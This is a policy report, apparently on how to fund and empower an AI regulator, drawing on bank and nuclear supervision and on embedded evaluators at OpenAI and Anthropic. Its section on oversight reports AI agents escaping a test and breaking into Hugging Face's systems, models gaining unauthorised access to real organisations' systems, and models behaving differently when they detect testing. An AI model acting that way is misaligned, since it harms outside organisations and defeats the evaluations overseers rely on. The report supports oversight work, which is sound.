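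The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss at will anyone who uses it. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, judges cases against companies and sues in court. In the majority's view, the president's power to dismiss officials makes government more accountable, because voters know whom to blame. The three dissenters answered that independent commissions had existed since 1887 and that the Constitution does not mention dismissal.

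The Court left the Federal Reserve out of its ruling because of the central bank's distinct history. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it upheld the job protection of the Fed's governors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An AI regulator could hardly claim the same exception, which rests on a tradition going back to the first national banks. The Court also declined to define the limits of executive power. An office that only investigated and published its findings might fall outside that power, but one that could fine a developer or halt a release almost certainly would not.

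The ruling probably also settles whether a president can dismiss SEC and CFTC commissioners at will. The SEC's statute never expressly protected its commissioners from dismissal, but courts and presidents assumed they were protected. Both agencies' statutes limit how many members may come from one party, but a president can leave the other seats empty. By January 2026 the SEC had no Democratic commissioner and the CFTC had only one member, its chairman.

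The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a minimum number of commissioners to be present, or a vote larger than a simple majority, before a commission can act. Such rules could stop a president from using an AI regulator to punish a developer that had fallen out of favour. But they could not make an idle regulator act, and they would slow a regulator's response to an emergency. Justice Gorsuch and the dissenters suggested that Congress might never have given commissions such broad powers had it known that presidents would control them.

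The decision also changes the case for protected funding. When a regulator's leaders were independent, funding outside Congress's yearly vote protected them from both Congress and the president. If the president can dismiss them, the same funding removes one of Congress's checks on the regulator but leaves the president's control intact. The ruling concerns only the president's powers, so it does not apply to state regulators such as New York's AI office.

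### Examiners inside large banks

Bank supervision offers AI regulators a tested way to examine a company's confidential information. An examination starts with a request for documents. Examiners then test samples, such as a few hundred loan files, to check whether the bank's records are accurate. They question managers, write a report and rate the bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (likely to fail). If they find a problem, they usually demand a correction privately first and issue formal orders only if the bank does not comply.

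Two legal rules make it easier for banks to be candid with examiners. The report and rating are confidential, and a bank that publishes them without permission breaks the law. A bank can also give examiners its lawyers' private advice without losing the right to withhold it from people who sue the bank. Without these protections, managers would have more reason to avoid putting bad news in writing.

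At the largest banks, teams of examiners work on the same institution all year. They read the reports that senior managers read, meet the staff who control risk and bring in specialists when needed. They can therefore notice a problem as it develops, whereas a yearly visit might find it months later. But long contact with one bank can make examiners too trusting. The OCC rotates the heads of these teams, and federal law requires senior examiners to wait one year after leaving the government before taking a job at a bank they supervised.

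Examiners' close access did not prevent a major failure at Wells Fargo, whose employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. In a review of its own work published in 2017, the OCC found that its examiners had known in early 2010 of about 700 internal complaints about the bank's sales practices but had not followed them up properly. The OCC did not penalise the bank until 2016. Examiners had the legal power, the money and the information, but they did not press the bank's managers hard enough. Because supervision is confidential, outsiders could not see this or complain about it at the time.

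Protecting confidential records is also expensive. The CFPB's inspector general rated the bureau's information security at 2 out of 5 and partly blamed staff losses, according to FedScoop's *Understaffed CFPB’s security program has foundational ‘weaknesses,’ OIG says*. The bureau's chief information officer replied that the report overlooked major improvements and that there had been no major breach in fiscal 2026. A breach at an AI regulator could do more harm, since a thief might take details of how to build or misuse a frontier model.

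### The levy of the UK's Financial Conduct Authority

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also sets its own levy, but it oversees a much wider range of firms than the OCC. It supervises about 42,000 businesses, from global banks to small financial advisers, on how they treat customers and behave in markets. It can license, investigate and fine firms, and write rules for them. Its budget for 2025–26 was about £780 million, nearly all paid by the firms it regulates.

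The FCA's board sets the budget and consults firms each year on how to divide it. Firms pay according to the type and amount of business they do, and the smallest pay a minimum fee. Parliament does not vote on the total, although its committees question the FCA's leaders and the Treasury appoints the board. FCA staff are not civil servants, so it can set their pay. The FCA keeps enough of its income from fines to cover the cost of enforcement and sends the rest to the Treasury. It passes the amount it keeps on to firms through lower fees, so more fines do not make it richer.

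The FCA's power to charge the firms it regulates works better for a growing mandate than the CFTC's reliance on Congress. When the FCA took over the regulation of some 50,000 consumer credit firms in 2014, including payday lenders, it could charge them for the work. After the CFTC's mandate grew in 2010, it had to ask Congress for more money and usually got less than it wanted.

Despite its funding, the FCA failed to protect investors in London Capital & Finance, a firm that collapsed in 2019 owing about £237 million to some 11,600 people. Elizabeth Gloster, a former judge who investigated the FCA's role, found that it had not supervised the firm properly. FCA staff had concentrated on the small part of the business that they regulated and missed warnings about the firm's bonds, which were largely outside their remit.

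### What carries over to AI developers

The way bank examiners obtain information is the easiest part of financial regulation to apply to frontier AI developers. Developers have the same reasons as banks to hide bad news, and confidentiality would weaken those reasons. There are also so few developers that a regulator could afford a permanent team at each. Placing ten resident examiners at each of ten developers would cost $30 million a year, assuming $300,000 per examiner. That is three times CAISI's budget but less than 3% of the OCC's.

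The OCC's funding model works partly because it has many banks to charge. If one of its 1,100 banks leaves, the others' bills barely change, whereas losing one large AI developer could remove half of a regulator's income. Examiners also learn what is normal by comparing a bank with dozens of similar ones. With only five or ten AI developers to compare, each using its own methods, they may not be able to tell whether an unusual result is a warning sign or just a different way of working.

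Banks also file quarterly accounts that use the same definitions of assets, loans and losses. The OCC uses these accounts to calculate each bank's fee and to spot trouble between examinations. AI developers have no equivalent and publish safety tests of their own choosing, so an AI regulator would first have to define what companies must measure and then check that they had measured it correctly.

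The most important difference between banks and AI developers is that a national bank cannot operate without a charter. It also often needs its supervisor's approval to merge or expand. Banks therefore have a strong reason to pay their supervisor's fees and to comply with an examiner's private requests, even when these are not formal orders. In most countries, an AI developer needs no permission to train or release a model. To give AI examiners the same influence, lawmakers would have to create a licence or write into law the powers to enter premises, inspect, charge fees and stop activities, which bank supervisors can often leave unused.

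## How nuclear regulators combine powers and funding

Nuclear power, unlike banking and AI, has a treaty that requires governments to give a safety regulator both powers and funding. The Convention on Nuclear Safety took effect in 1996 and covers civil nuclear power plants. Article 8, which the Red Cross federation IFRC (2020) reproduces, requires each member country to have a regulator with "adequate authority, competence and financial and human resources" for its job, and to keep the regulator's work effectively separate from that of any organisation that promotes nuclear energy. Article 2, in the copy that the nuclear security organisation NTI publishes, defines a regulator as a body with legal authority to grant licences. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI would meet that definition.

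The safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes the peaceful use of nuclear technology, require a government to give its nuclear regulator the legal authority, competence and resources to carry out its statutory duties. The government must also protect the regulator's safety decisions from anyone with an interest in the outcome. The standards treat adequate funding as a condition of independence, which makes sense because a regulator that cannot afford its own experts has to rely on the operator's.

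Neither the treaty nor the standards set a minimum budget or specify who should pay. Countries must report on how they meet their treaty obligations and submit the reports to peer review at periodic meetings (IAEA, 2024), but nobody can fine a government that underfunds its regulator. When the Fukushima disaster happened in 2011, Japan had belonged to the treaty for more than fourteen years, but its regulator was still part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

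### The American split of 1974

Until the mid-1970s, the US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and critics argued that the promotion was weakening the regulation. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 broke up the commission. Research, promotion and weapons work went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, while licensing and safety went to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975 under five commissioners with fixed terms.

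A company needs a construction permit from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a reactor and an operating licence to run it, or a combined licence that covers both. An operating licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it for 20 years at a time. The NRC also writes safety rules, inspects plants, and can change, suspend or revoke a licence.

In March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. Neither of its two working reactors restarted until 1989. A shutdown like this usually costs an owner far more than a fine. The NRC can fine a company a few hundred thousand dollars a day for each violation, whereas a 1,000-megawatt reactor that sells electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour loses $960,000 in revenue each day it is idle.

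### Hourly fees, annual fees and the vote of Congress

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges by the hour for work it does for a particular company, such as a licence review or an inspection. The 1952 law on charges for services allows these fees but not charges for general costs, so Congress authorised annual fees separately in the 1980s. In a 1990 deficit-reduction law, Congress told the NRC to recover about 100% of its budget from the industry.

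Companies objected that they were paying for work that did nothing for them, such as help for foreign regulators. In response, Congress gradually lowered the share of the budget that fees had to cover, reaching 90% by 2005. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act of 2019 restored the target of about 100%, but applies it only after subtracting a list of "excluded activities", which taxpayers fund. It also limits the annual fee for a reactor, as far as practicable, to its 2015 level plus inflation.

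As with the SEC, Congress still has to appropriate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) whole budget each year, and the fees repay the Treasury. For fiscal 2026, Congress passed the budget in January and the NRC published its final fees in June, more than eight months into the fiscal year. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) divides the budget as follows.

| Source of money, fiscal 2026 | Amount |
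|---|---|
| Taxpayers, for excluded activities | $152.6 million |
| Hourly and other service fees | $188.2 million |
| Annual fees | $630.6 million |
| **Total budget** | **$971.5 million** |

Companies cover about 84% of the budget of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), but they cannot lower their fees by persuading the agency to use its unspent money. When several asked it to do so in 2026, the NRC replied that it would need direction from Congress.

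The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) charges an annual fee of $5,554,000 for each of the 95 operating power reactors in the United States, plus $325,000 towards the oversight of spent fuel and closed reactors. To set the main fee, the NRC takes its budget for power reactors, subtracts what it expects to earn from hourly fees, makes small adjustments, and divides the result equally among the reactors. The fee is therefore the same for large and medium-sized reactors. The NRC has a sliding scale for small modular reactors, but none yet operates in the country.

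### One applicant's bill

The NRC's standard hourly rate for fiscal 2026 is $337, calculated by dividing $788.9 million of costs by about 2.34 million hours of direct work. Of that rate, $154 covers pay and benefits for the staff who do the work, and the rest covers supporting staff, buildings, computers and administration. Companies developing advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154, which leaves out these overheads.

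The NRC publishes maximum charges for licensing an advanced reactor in two steps, a construction permit and an operating licence. Each step has one maximum for each of two hourly rates. The rates differ by $183, so dividing the difference between the maximums by $183 gives the number of staff hours they assume. For a construction permit, the maximums are $18,334,000 and $10,007,000, which implies about 45,500 hours. The remaining $3 million in each maximum is for outside contractors. The same calculation for an operating licence gives 60,000 hours and $1.5 million for contractors.

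| | Staff hours | Contractors | Bill at $337 an hour | Bill at $154 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction permit | 45,500 | $3.0 million | $18.3 million | $10.0 million |
| Operating licence | 60,000 | $1.5 million | $21.7 million | $10.7 million |
| **Both** | 105,500 | $4.5 million | $40.1 million | $20.7 million |

The reduced rate saves this company about $19 million, but the company still pays almost $21 million before it sells any electricity, and it pays separately for advice before it applies. A simple or well-prepared application should cost less because the NRC can set a lower maximum for it.

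For most developers, the NRC's charges are a small part of the cost of approval. NuScale, an American developer of small reactors, said it had spent more than $500 million preparing its first design application. But $21 million in NRC charges is a lot for a start-up with no revenue, which must pay whether or not the NRC approves its application.

### How the fees shape the NRC's work

Reactor owners split a bill from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), so the fee for each reactor depends on how many others are paying. In fiscal 2026 the Palisades reactor in Michigan rejoined the fee-paying group. Without it, the other 94 reactors would each have paid about $59,000 more. If the NRC's costs stayed the same and ten reactors closed, the annual fee would rise by about $650,000. With only 80 reactors left, the fee would exceed the legal limit of about $6.5 million, and either the NRC would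 have to cut spending or Congress would have to provide other funding.

Fees tend to vary more when fewer payers share them. Only one private company pays the annual fee for uranium recovery, and its charge rose from $27,700 to $50,300 in a year. These sums are small, but an AI levy would also have few payers, so its fees could vary in the same way.

Existing plants also pay more when the NRC finishes work for newcomers. The NRC's expected income from hourly fees on the power-reactor group fell by $15.5 million in fiscal 2026, partly because it had completed its review of a NuScale design and partly because of the government shutdown. That drop alone added about $163,000 to each reactor's annual fee.

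The hourly rate the NRC charges rose by nearly 6% because it had fewer staff hours over which to spread its overheads. It expected to lose direct staff equivalent to about 121 full-time posts, mainly through resignations, but its overheads hardly fell.

Some of the NRC's work does not benefit those who currently pay its fees. The NRC has to write rules for a new type of reactor before anyone can apply to build one, and a university with a research reactor cannot afford the fees a power company pays. In 2026, the amounts excluded from fee recovery included $19.2 million to prepare for advanced reactors, $13.7 million to cover exemptions for non-profit educational institutions and $14.4 million for general homeland security work. An AI regulator would need similar funding from outside fees to study a kind of model that no developer had yet built.

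When a regulator charges by the hour, reporting a problem can lead to a bill. The NRC addresses this in its fee schedule for users of radioactive materials, which exempts extra inspections that follow third-party allegations. A worker who raises a concern therefore does not trigger an hourly charge for the employer, although annual fees or taxpayers still cover the cost.

### The ADVANCE Act's cheaper reviews and new mission

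Congress changed the NRC's fees and mandate together in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024, which had strong support from both parties. The Act created a reduced hourly rate for advanced reactor applicants. Taxpayers cover the overheads these applicants no longer pay, $19.4 million in fiscal 2026, so operators of existing reactors do not subsidise future competitors.

The Act also required the NRC to regulate efficiently and in a way that "does not unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025, the commissioners adopted a new mission statement that describes their job as protecting the public by enabling the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

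Supporters of the change argue that excessive caution also harms people, because a country that does not build reactors may burn more coal and gas. Critics feared that the NRC would start to put the industry's growth ahead of safety. The wording can be read either way, since a regulator can be quick without being lenient. Much depends on who decides which limits are unnecessary.

### Executive Order 14300

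President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), requires the NRC to include "facilitating nuclear power" in its mission. It also sets a national goal of 400 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2050, four times the 2024 level. The NRC must decide on a new reactor within 18 months and on the continued operation of an existing one within a year. Caps on the NRC's hourly fees are meant to enforce these deadlines. The order also calls for staff cuts, though it allows some teams to grow, including those that license new reactors.

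Trump's case rests partly on how few reactors the NRC has approved, but the figures in his order cannot separate the NRC's effect from other causes. According to the order, the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were completed, and only two authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The other causes include electricity demand that grew more slowly after the 1970s than utilities had expected, natural gas that later became cheap, and the cost of construction. The two newer reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost more than $30 billion.

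A slow review costs the applicant more but does not increase the NRC's budget that year, because Congress has already fixed the total and extra hourly income only reduces the annual fees. The NRC might use a heavy workload to justify a larger request to Congress, but that incentive is much weaker than the order implies in its claim that the NRC's long reviews "maximize fees".

The fee caps began on 1 October 2026, before the NRC had written the deadlines that the caps were meant to enforce. If a review exceeds its cap, the NRC must continue the review but cannot charge the extra cost to the applicant or to other companies. It can raise the cap only for "applicant failure", meaning a substantial delay or extra work that a diligent applicant could have avoided and that the NRC did not cause. A review that ran 10,000 hours over would cost the Treasury $3.4 million at the standard rate.

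Some commenters warned that staff would avoid work likely to exceed a cap and that applicants might stall. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission disagreed, predicting that the caps would encourage staff to find serious safety problems early. There is no record yet to test either view. Drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, which is a reason for concern. The nuclear caps do not force staff to approve anything, but managers will have to explain every overrun.

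The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rule changes in March 2026, three of them complete, on subjects from radiation limits to public hearings. The order had asked for proposals by late February, but the NRC planned to publish most of them between late March and July. It had to finish the whole revision by 23 November, while losing many of the people who normally examine such changes.

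### Who controls the NRC

The order required the NRC to reorganise in consultation with a team from the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting initiative, and to rewrite its rules with the White House budget office. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Commissioner Christopher Hanson without giving a reason. The NRC's statute allows dismissal only for cause, but that protection is probably unenforceable after *Trump v. Slaughter*.

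The NRC's fees did nothing to prevent any of this, and a levy on developers would not by itself protect an AI regulator either.

Another provision of the order partly reverses the 1974 split. When the Department of Energy or the Pentagon has tested a reactor design and shown that it works safely, the NRC is to examine only the new risks that come with civilian use. This could avoid a lot of duplicate work. However, the Department of Energy inherited the promotional side of the old Atomic Energy Commission, so some of the safety judgement would return to an organisation that wants more reactors. The NRC would still issue the licence, so it is hard to argue that the arrangement clearly breaches Article 8.

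### Resident inspectors

The NRC began posting inspectors permanently at nuclear plants in the late 1970s and extended the practice to every operating site after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Most sites have at least two. They walk through the plant, watch the control room, check repairs and read the operator's reports of faults. Specialists from NRC offices visit to examine subjects that need more expertise.

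These inspectors are federal employees. The NRC pays their salaries and bills the plant's owner for their time, so the owner cannot reward or punish an inspector through pay. The NRC charges $337 an hour, and such staff average 1,481 hours of direct work a year, so one inspector costs about $499,000 a year. At that rate, placing ten examiners at each of ten AI developers would cost about $50 million a year instead of $30 million.

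NRC rules require a plant's owner to give inspectors free office space and to let them in as readily as regular employees. Plant staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. To guard against capture, the NRC normally limits an inspector to seven years at one site and bars inspectors from owning shares in the companies they regulate. A drawback of rotation is that each new inspector needs time to learn how the plant works.

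The NRC's constant access to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio did not prevent a near miss there. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. Inspectors had seen signs of the leak but had not understood how serious they were. NRC staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for checks by the end of 2001, but the agency let the plant run until February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to save the owner money strongly influenced the delay. As at Wells Fargo, the regulator had power and access but did not press the company hard enough.

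### Britain's charges

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) became a separate public corporation in 2014. Its inspectors had previously worked within the Health and Safety Executive, which had struggled to hire nuclear specialists on civil-service pay. A nuclear site needs a licence from the ONR, which can attach conditions and stop work it considers unsafe.

The ONR recovers well over 90% of its costs from the companies it regulates, billing them for its inspectors' time and a share of its general costs. Government grants cover most of the rest. The NRC, by contrast, gets more than three-quarters of its fee income from annual fees. A British operator with a troubled site therefore pays more of the cost of regulating it than an American operator would, because other reactor operators share more of that cost in the United States.

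The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) does not need Parliament to appropriate the money it receives from industry each year, so a deadlock over public spending would not close it. But secure funding does not determine how cautious a regulator should be. In November 2025 a government-commissioned taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton concluded that British nuclear regulation had become too complex and risk-averse, and was adding to the cost of new plants.

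### Japan after Fukushima

Before the Fukushima disaster, Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials moved between regulatory and promotional jobs in the ministry during their careers. In 2012, an independent commission appointed by the Japanese parliament called the disaster "man-made" and found that the regulator had served the interests of the power companies. The regulator had known that a tsunami could threaten the plant but had not made the operator act.

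Japan's parliament abolished the agency that year and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners make their own decisions. The Authority is attached to the Environment Ministry, and the law restricts its staff from moving to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 it absorbed a technical support organisation, which added several hundred specialists to its staff. Its money comes through the state budget, partly from a tax on electricity sales, so it does not depend on fees from reactor owners.

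The new Authority can require old reactors to meet new safety standards before they restart. In November 2024 it refused a reactor at Tsuruga permission to restart because it could not rule out an active earthquake fault underneath, its first such refusal. The reform combined new leadership, stronger powers and more expertise, so nobody can tell how much each contributed. Still, the case suggests that separating a regulator from the industry's promoters can matter more than whether taxpayers or companies fund it.

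### How far reactors resemble AI models

The NRC can spread its costs over 95 reactors, most of which will run for decades. Constellation, the largest operator, owns about a fifth of them, so it pays a smaller share of the bill than the leading AI developer would under a levy on revenue. Operating reactors can also afford the fees. A 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time and sells power at $40 per megawatt-hour earns about $315 million a year, and its annual fees take just under 2% of that. An owner can close a reactor but cannot move it to a country with lower fees, whereas an AI developer can train its next model abroad.

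The NRC licenses plants before they operate, so it has control when a company most needs its approval. Once a plant is running, inspectors know where it is and can see whether it has stopped. An AI developer, by contrast, can copy a model to thousands of computers in a few minutes, and if it publishes the model's parameters, a regulator cannot recall every copy. Evaluators posted inside AI companies would therefore help most before a model is released.

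Reactors also change slowly. A review that takes 18 months is short compared with a 40-year licence, and lessons from one plant often apply to others of the same design. Frontier developers replace their leading models within months, so an AI regulator that took 18 months would often be reviewing a model its developer had already replaced.

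## Overseeing technology that is private and partly secret

In June 2026 Representative Jay Obernolte, the sponsor of the House bill on CAISI, proposed raising the office's authorization from $20 million a year to $100 million. FedScoop reported that he withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know exactly what the office would need. The committee's senior Democrat said she would have supported it.

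Lawmakers want to know a regulator's workload before they set its budget, but developers hold most of the information that determines that workload, and the regulator needs money and legal access to get it.

### Work that outsiders cannot count

Suppose ten developers each release three models a year, and one evaluation costs $200,000, Curl's figure for an audit. Evaluating every released model once would cost $6 million. But developers also train models they use only internally. If they train one to five of these for every model they release, evaluating all of them, released and internal, would cost $12 million to $36 million, and lawmakers cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth.

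Internal models matter because a dangerous failure can happen long before a release. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped from a test at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. OpenAI itself was slow to understand it. Its engineers had noticed some unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp what it meant until an audit in July, according to Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*

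There may be many more such cases. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". No court has tested that claim yet. If even half of those incidents did show a loss of control, a budget based on publicly known incidents would have been far too small.

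Lawmakers could start cheaply by requiring every developer to file a short confidential report each year listing its large training runs, the models it uses internally and its serious incidents. One or two analysts could read ten of these reports. Developers that wanted light oversight would have a reason to interpret these categories narrowly, but lawmakers would at least have a first estimate of the activity to be overseen.

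### From published reports to inspectors on site

Requiring developers to publish reports is the weakest way to obtain information. The regulator needs only a few analysts, but they must know the technology well enough to notice what a report leaves out. California's law lets a developer redact trade secrets if it describes and justifies the redactions as far as it can and keeps the full version for five years. Companies can also control what outsiders publish. The nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) disclosed that it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post about the results.

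Developers can tell a regulator more in confidence than they can in public. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. A regulator needs analysts and secure computers to handle such reports, and someone on duty who can judge how serious urgent incidents are. But a company can report only what it understands, and in May OpenAI did not understand what its agents were doing.

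If a regulator can demand documents, it can check a company's summary against the original records. It needs engineers to work out which records to ask for and lawyers to defend the demand if the company challenges it. The volume of records can be enormous. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Reading all the transcripts at ten minutes each would take a person 23,500 hours, or a year's direct work for about sixteen NRC inspectors.

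A regulator would therefore need AI to do most of the reading. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, tried this when they investigated the Hugging Face incident. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, later wrote that the AI agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Engineers would have to check the AI's work, so using AI would reduce staffing needs less than it seems.

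Interviews require lawyers and engineers but hardly any computing power. Employees can point out problems that nobody wrote down, if they feel free to talk. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. A statute could make it illegal to punish employees for answering a regulator's questions.

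A regulator with access to the model itself can run its own tests. OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without some of its safeguards, as well as the model's raw reasoning. Engineers and computing power then become the main costs. Tests of a model's ability to hack or to help make biological weapons may also require secure rooms and staff with security clearances. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) points out that foreign nationals cannot get these clearances, which shrinks an already small pool of recruits.

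Test results also need careful interpretation. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make sure results show much beyond the test's specific settings. Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, as Apollo found in earlier research with OpenAI.

Inspectors on site can use all these sources together and watch a training run while there is still time to change it. On-site inspection is also the most expensive option, because the regulator needs permanent staff at every developer, secure equipment, and lawyers to settle disputes over access. The earlier estimates of $30 million to $50 million a year are based on bank and nuclear inspectors, and AI specialists could cost considerably more.

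### The price of a testing team

Thomas gives roughly $1 million a year as a benchmark for hiring a high-quality AI engineer. At that rate, CAISI's $10 million would pay for ten engineers and leave no money for anything else.

The table estimates the cost of a modest testing team at federal pay and at Thomas's benchmark. The highest ordinary federal salary in 2026 is $197,200, or about $270,000 with benefits. The cost of outside evaluations is based on Curl's price. The $3 an hour for renting an AI chip and the $2 million for secure rooms and computers are assumptions.

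| Yearly cost | Engineers on federal pay | Engineers at $1 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 20 engineers | $5.4 million | $20.0 million |
| 10 lawyers, security officers and administrators on federal pay | $2.7 million | $2.7 million |
| 64 rented AI chips, running all year | $1.7 million | $1.7 million |
| 15 outside evaluations | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| Secure rooms and computers | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
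| **Total** | **$14.8 million** | **$29.4 million** |

Even on federal pay, this team would cost almost 50% more than CAISI received in 2026. With engineers at $1 million each, it would cost more than the $27 million the administration requested for the whole office in 2027.

Running standard tests is a small part of the expense. In 2025 researchers on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a Princeton-led project, ran 21,730 tests of AI agents for about $40,000. Most of the money in the table pays for people, who design new tests and interpret the results.

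### How much a government can pay

American agencies can exceed the ordinary pay limit in several ways. With approval from the government's personnel and budget offices, an agency can pay a few critical specialists up to $253,100, and the president can approve more. The Department of Homeland Security's pay system for cybersecurity staff allows up to 150% of that figure, or about $380,000, in limited circumstances. Financial regulators such as the OCC and the SEC set their own pay scales, which are higher than those of most agencies.

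Other hiring authorities speed up hiring or let agencies avoid the pay scale. In 2023 the government's personnel office let agencies hire some AI specialists directly, without the usual ranking of applicants, but this did not raise their pay. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, an agency can borrow people from universities and some nonprofits for up to two years, with a possible extension to four, and reimburse their full salary. It cannot use the Act to borrow an engineer from a commercial AI developer. If an agency hires a developer's former employee who still owns shares in the company, that person would generally have to sell them, which can be hard if the company is private, or stay out of decisions that affect it.

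One of Thomas's main arguments for a private self-regulatory body is that Congress does not let civil servants earn $1 million and has never given a direct regulator all of such a body's advantages at once, including flexible pay and industry funding. He is right that regulators cannot earn $1 million, although the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned electricity company, pays its chief executive several times that. But the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) already combines industry funding with its own pay scale, so a public AI regulator could have both without a new kind of institution.

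The $1 million benchmark is also what it would take to match industry pay, and some good people will work for less. UK AISI pays most of its technical recruits far less, but it can offer them unusual access and a public purpose. A regulator might therefore pay market rates to a few specialists it cannot otherwise hire and ordinary public salaries to the rest. If three of the 20 engineers in the table earned $1 million and the others stayed on federal pay, the team would cost about $17 million.

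### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. If this worked, companies could give the public much of the information a regulator would need, without waiting for a law. By early December OpenAI had signed agreements with four evaluators, and Anthropic had named its first.

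That evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Faculty directly and has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. In October, Anthropic was still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), endorsed by more than 100 researchers and others, calls for evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the developer. That condition is hard to reconcile with the joint business group Accenture already ran with Anthropic.

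OpenAI announced its four evaluators on 16 November. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, set out the terms of its access in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Starting in early December, its staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning, many past transcripts and some of OpenAI's own safety evaluations. They may ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether they get it. OpenAI also has to approve each member of the team.

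Transluce takes no payment for this pilot, while OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and desks. Transluce controls its report's conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full report. The pilot is one of the few ways anyone outside OpenAI can examine its internal-only models, which outsiders know least about. But Transluce cannot publish any results about these models, so the public will learn nothing about them from the pilot.

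The other agreements differ. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their own safeguards. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI chooses which employees the evaluators may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility, but not because it is unfavourable. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

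Transluce acknowledges that none of this amounts to an employee's access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that no evaluator can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In December, Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had treated Apollo's assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

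The evaluators' right to describe limits on their evaluations is valuable. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused, and Apollo can explain how redactions affected its conclusions. But Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

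### Voluntary access compared with a legal right

The Hugging Face investigation is a good test of what a legal right would add. METR and Redwood were due to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

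A regulator with a right of access would not need a developer to invite it back. It could stay as long as the work required, choose whom to interview, and penalise a company that withheld transcripts. Developers could not offer each evaluator different terms, or drop one whose findings they disliked.

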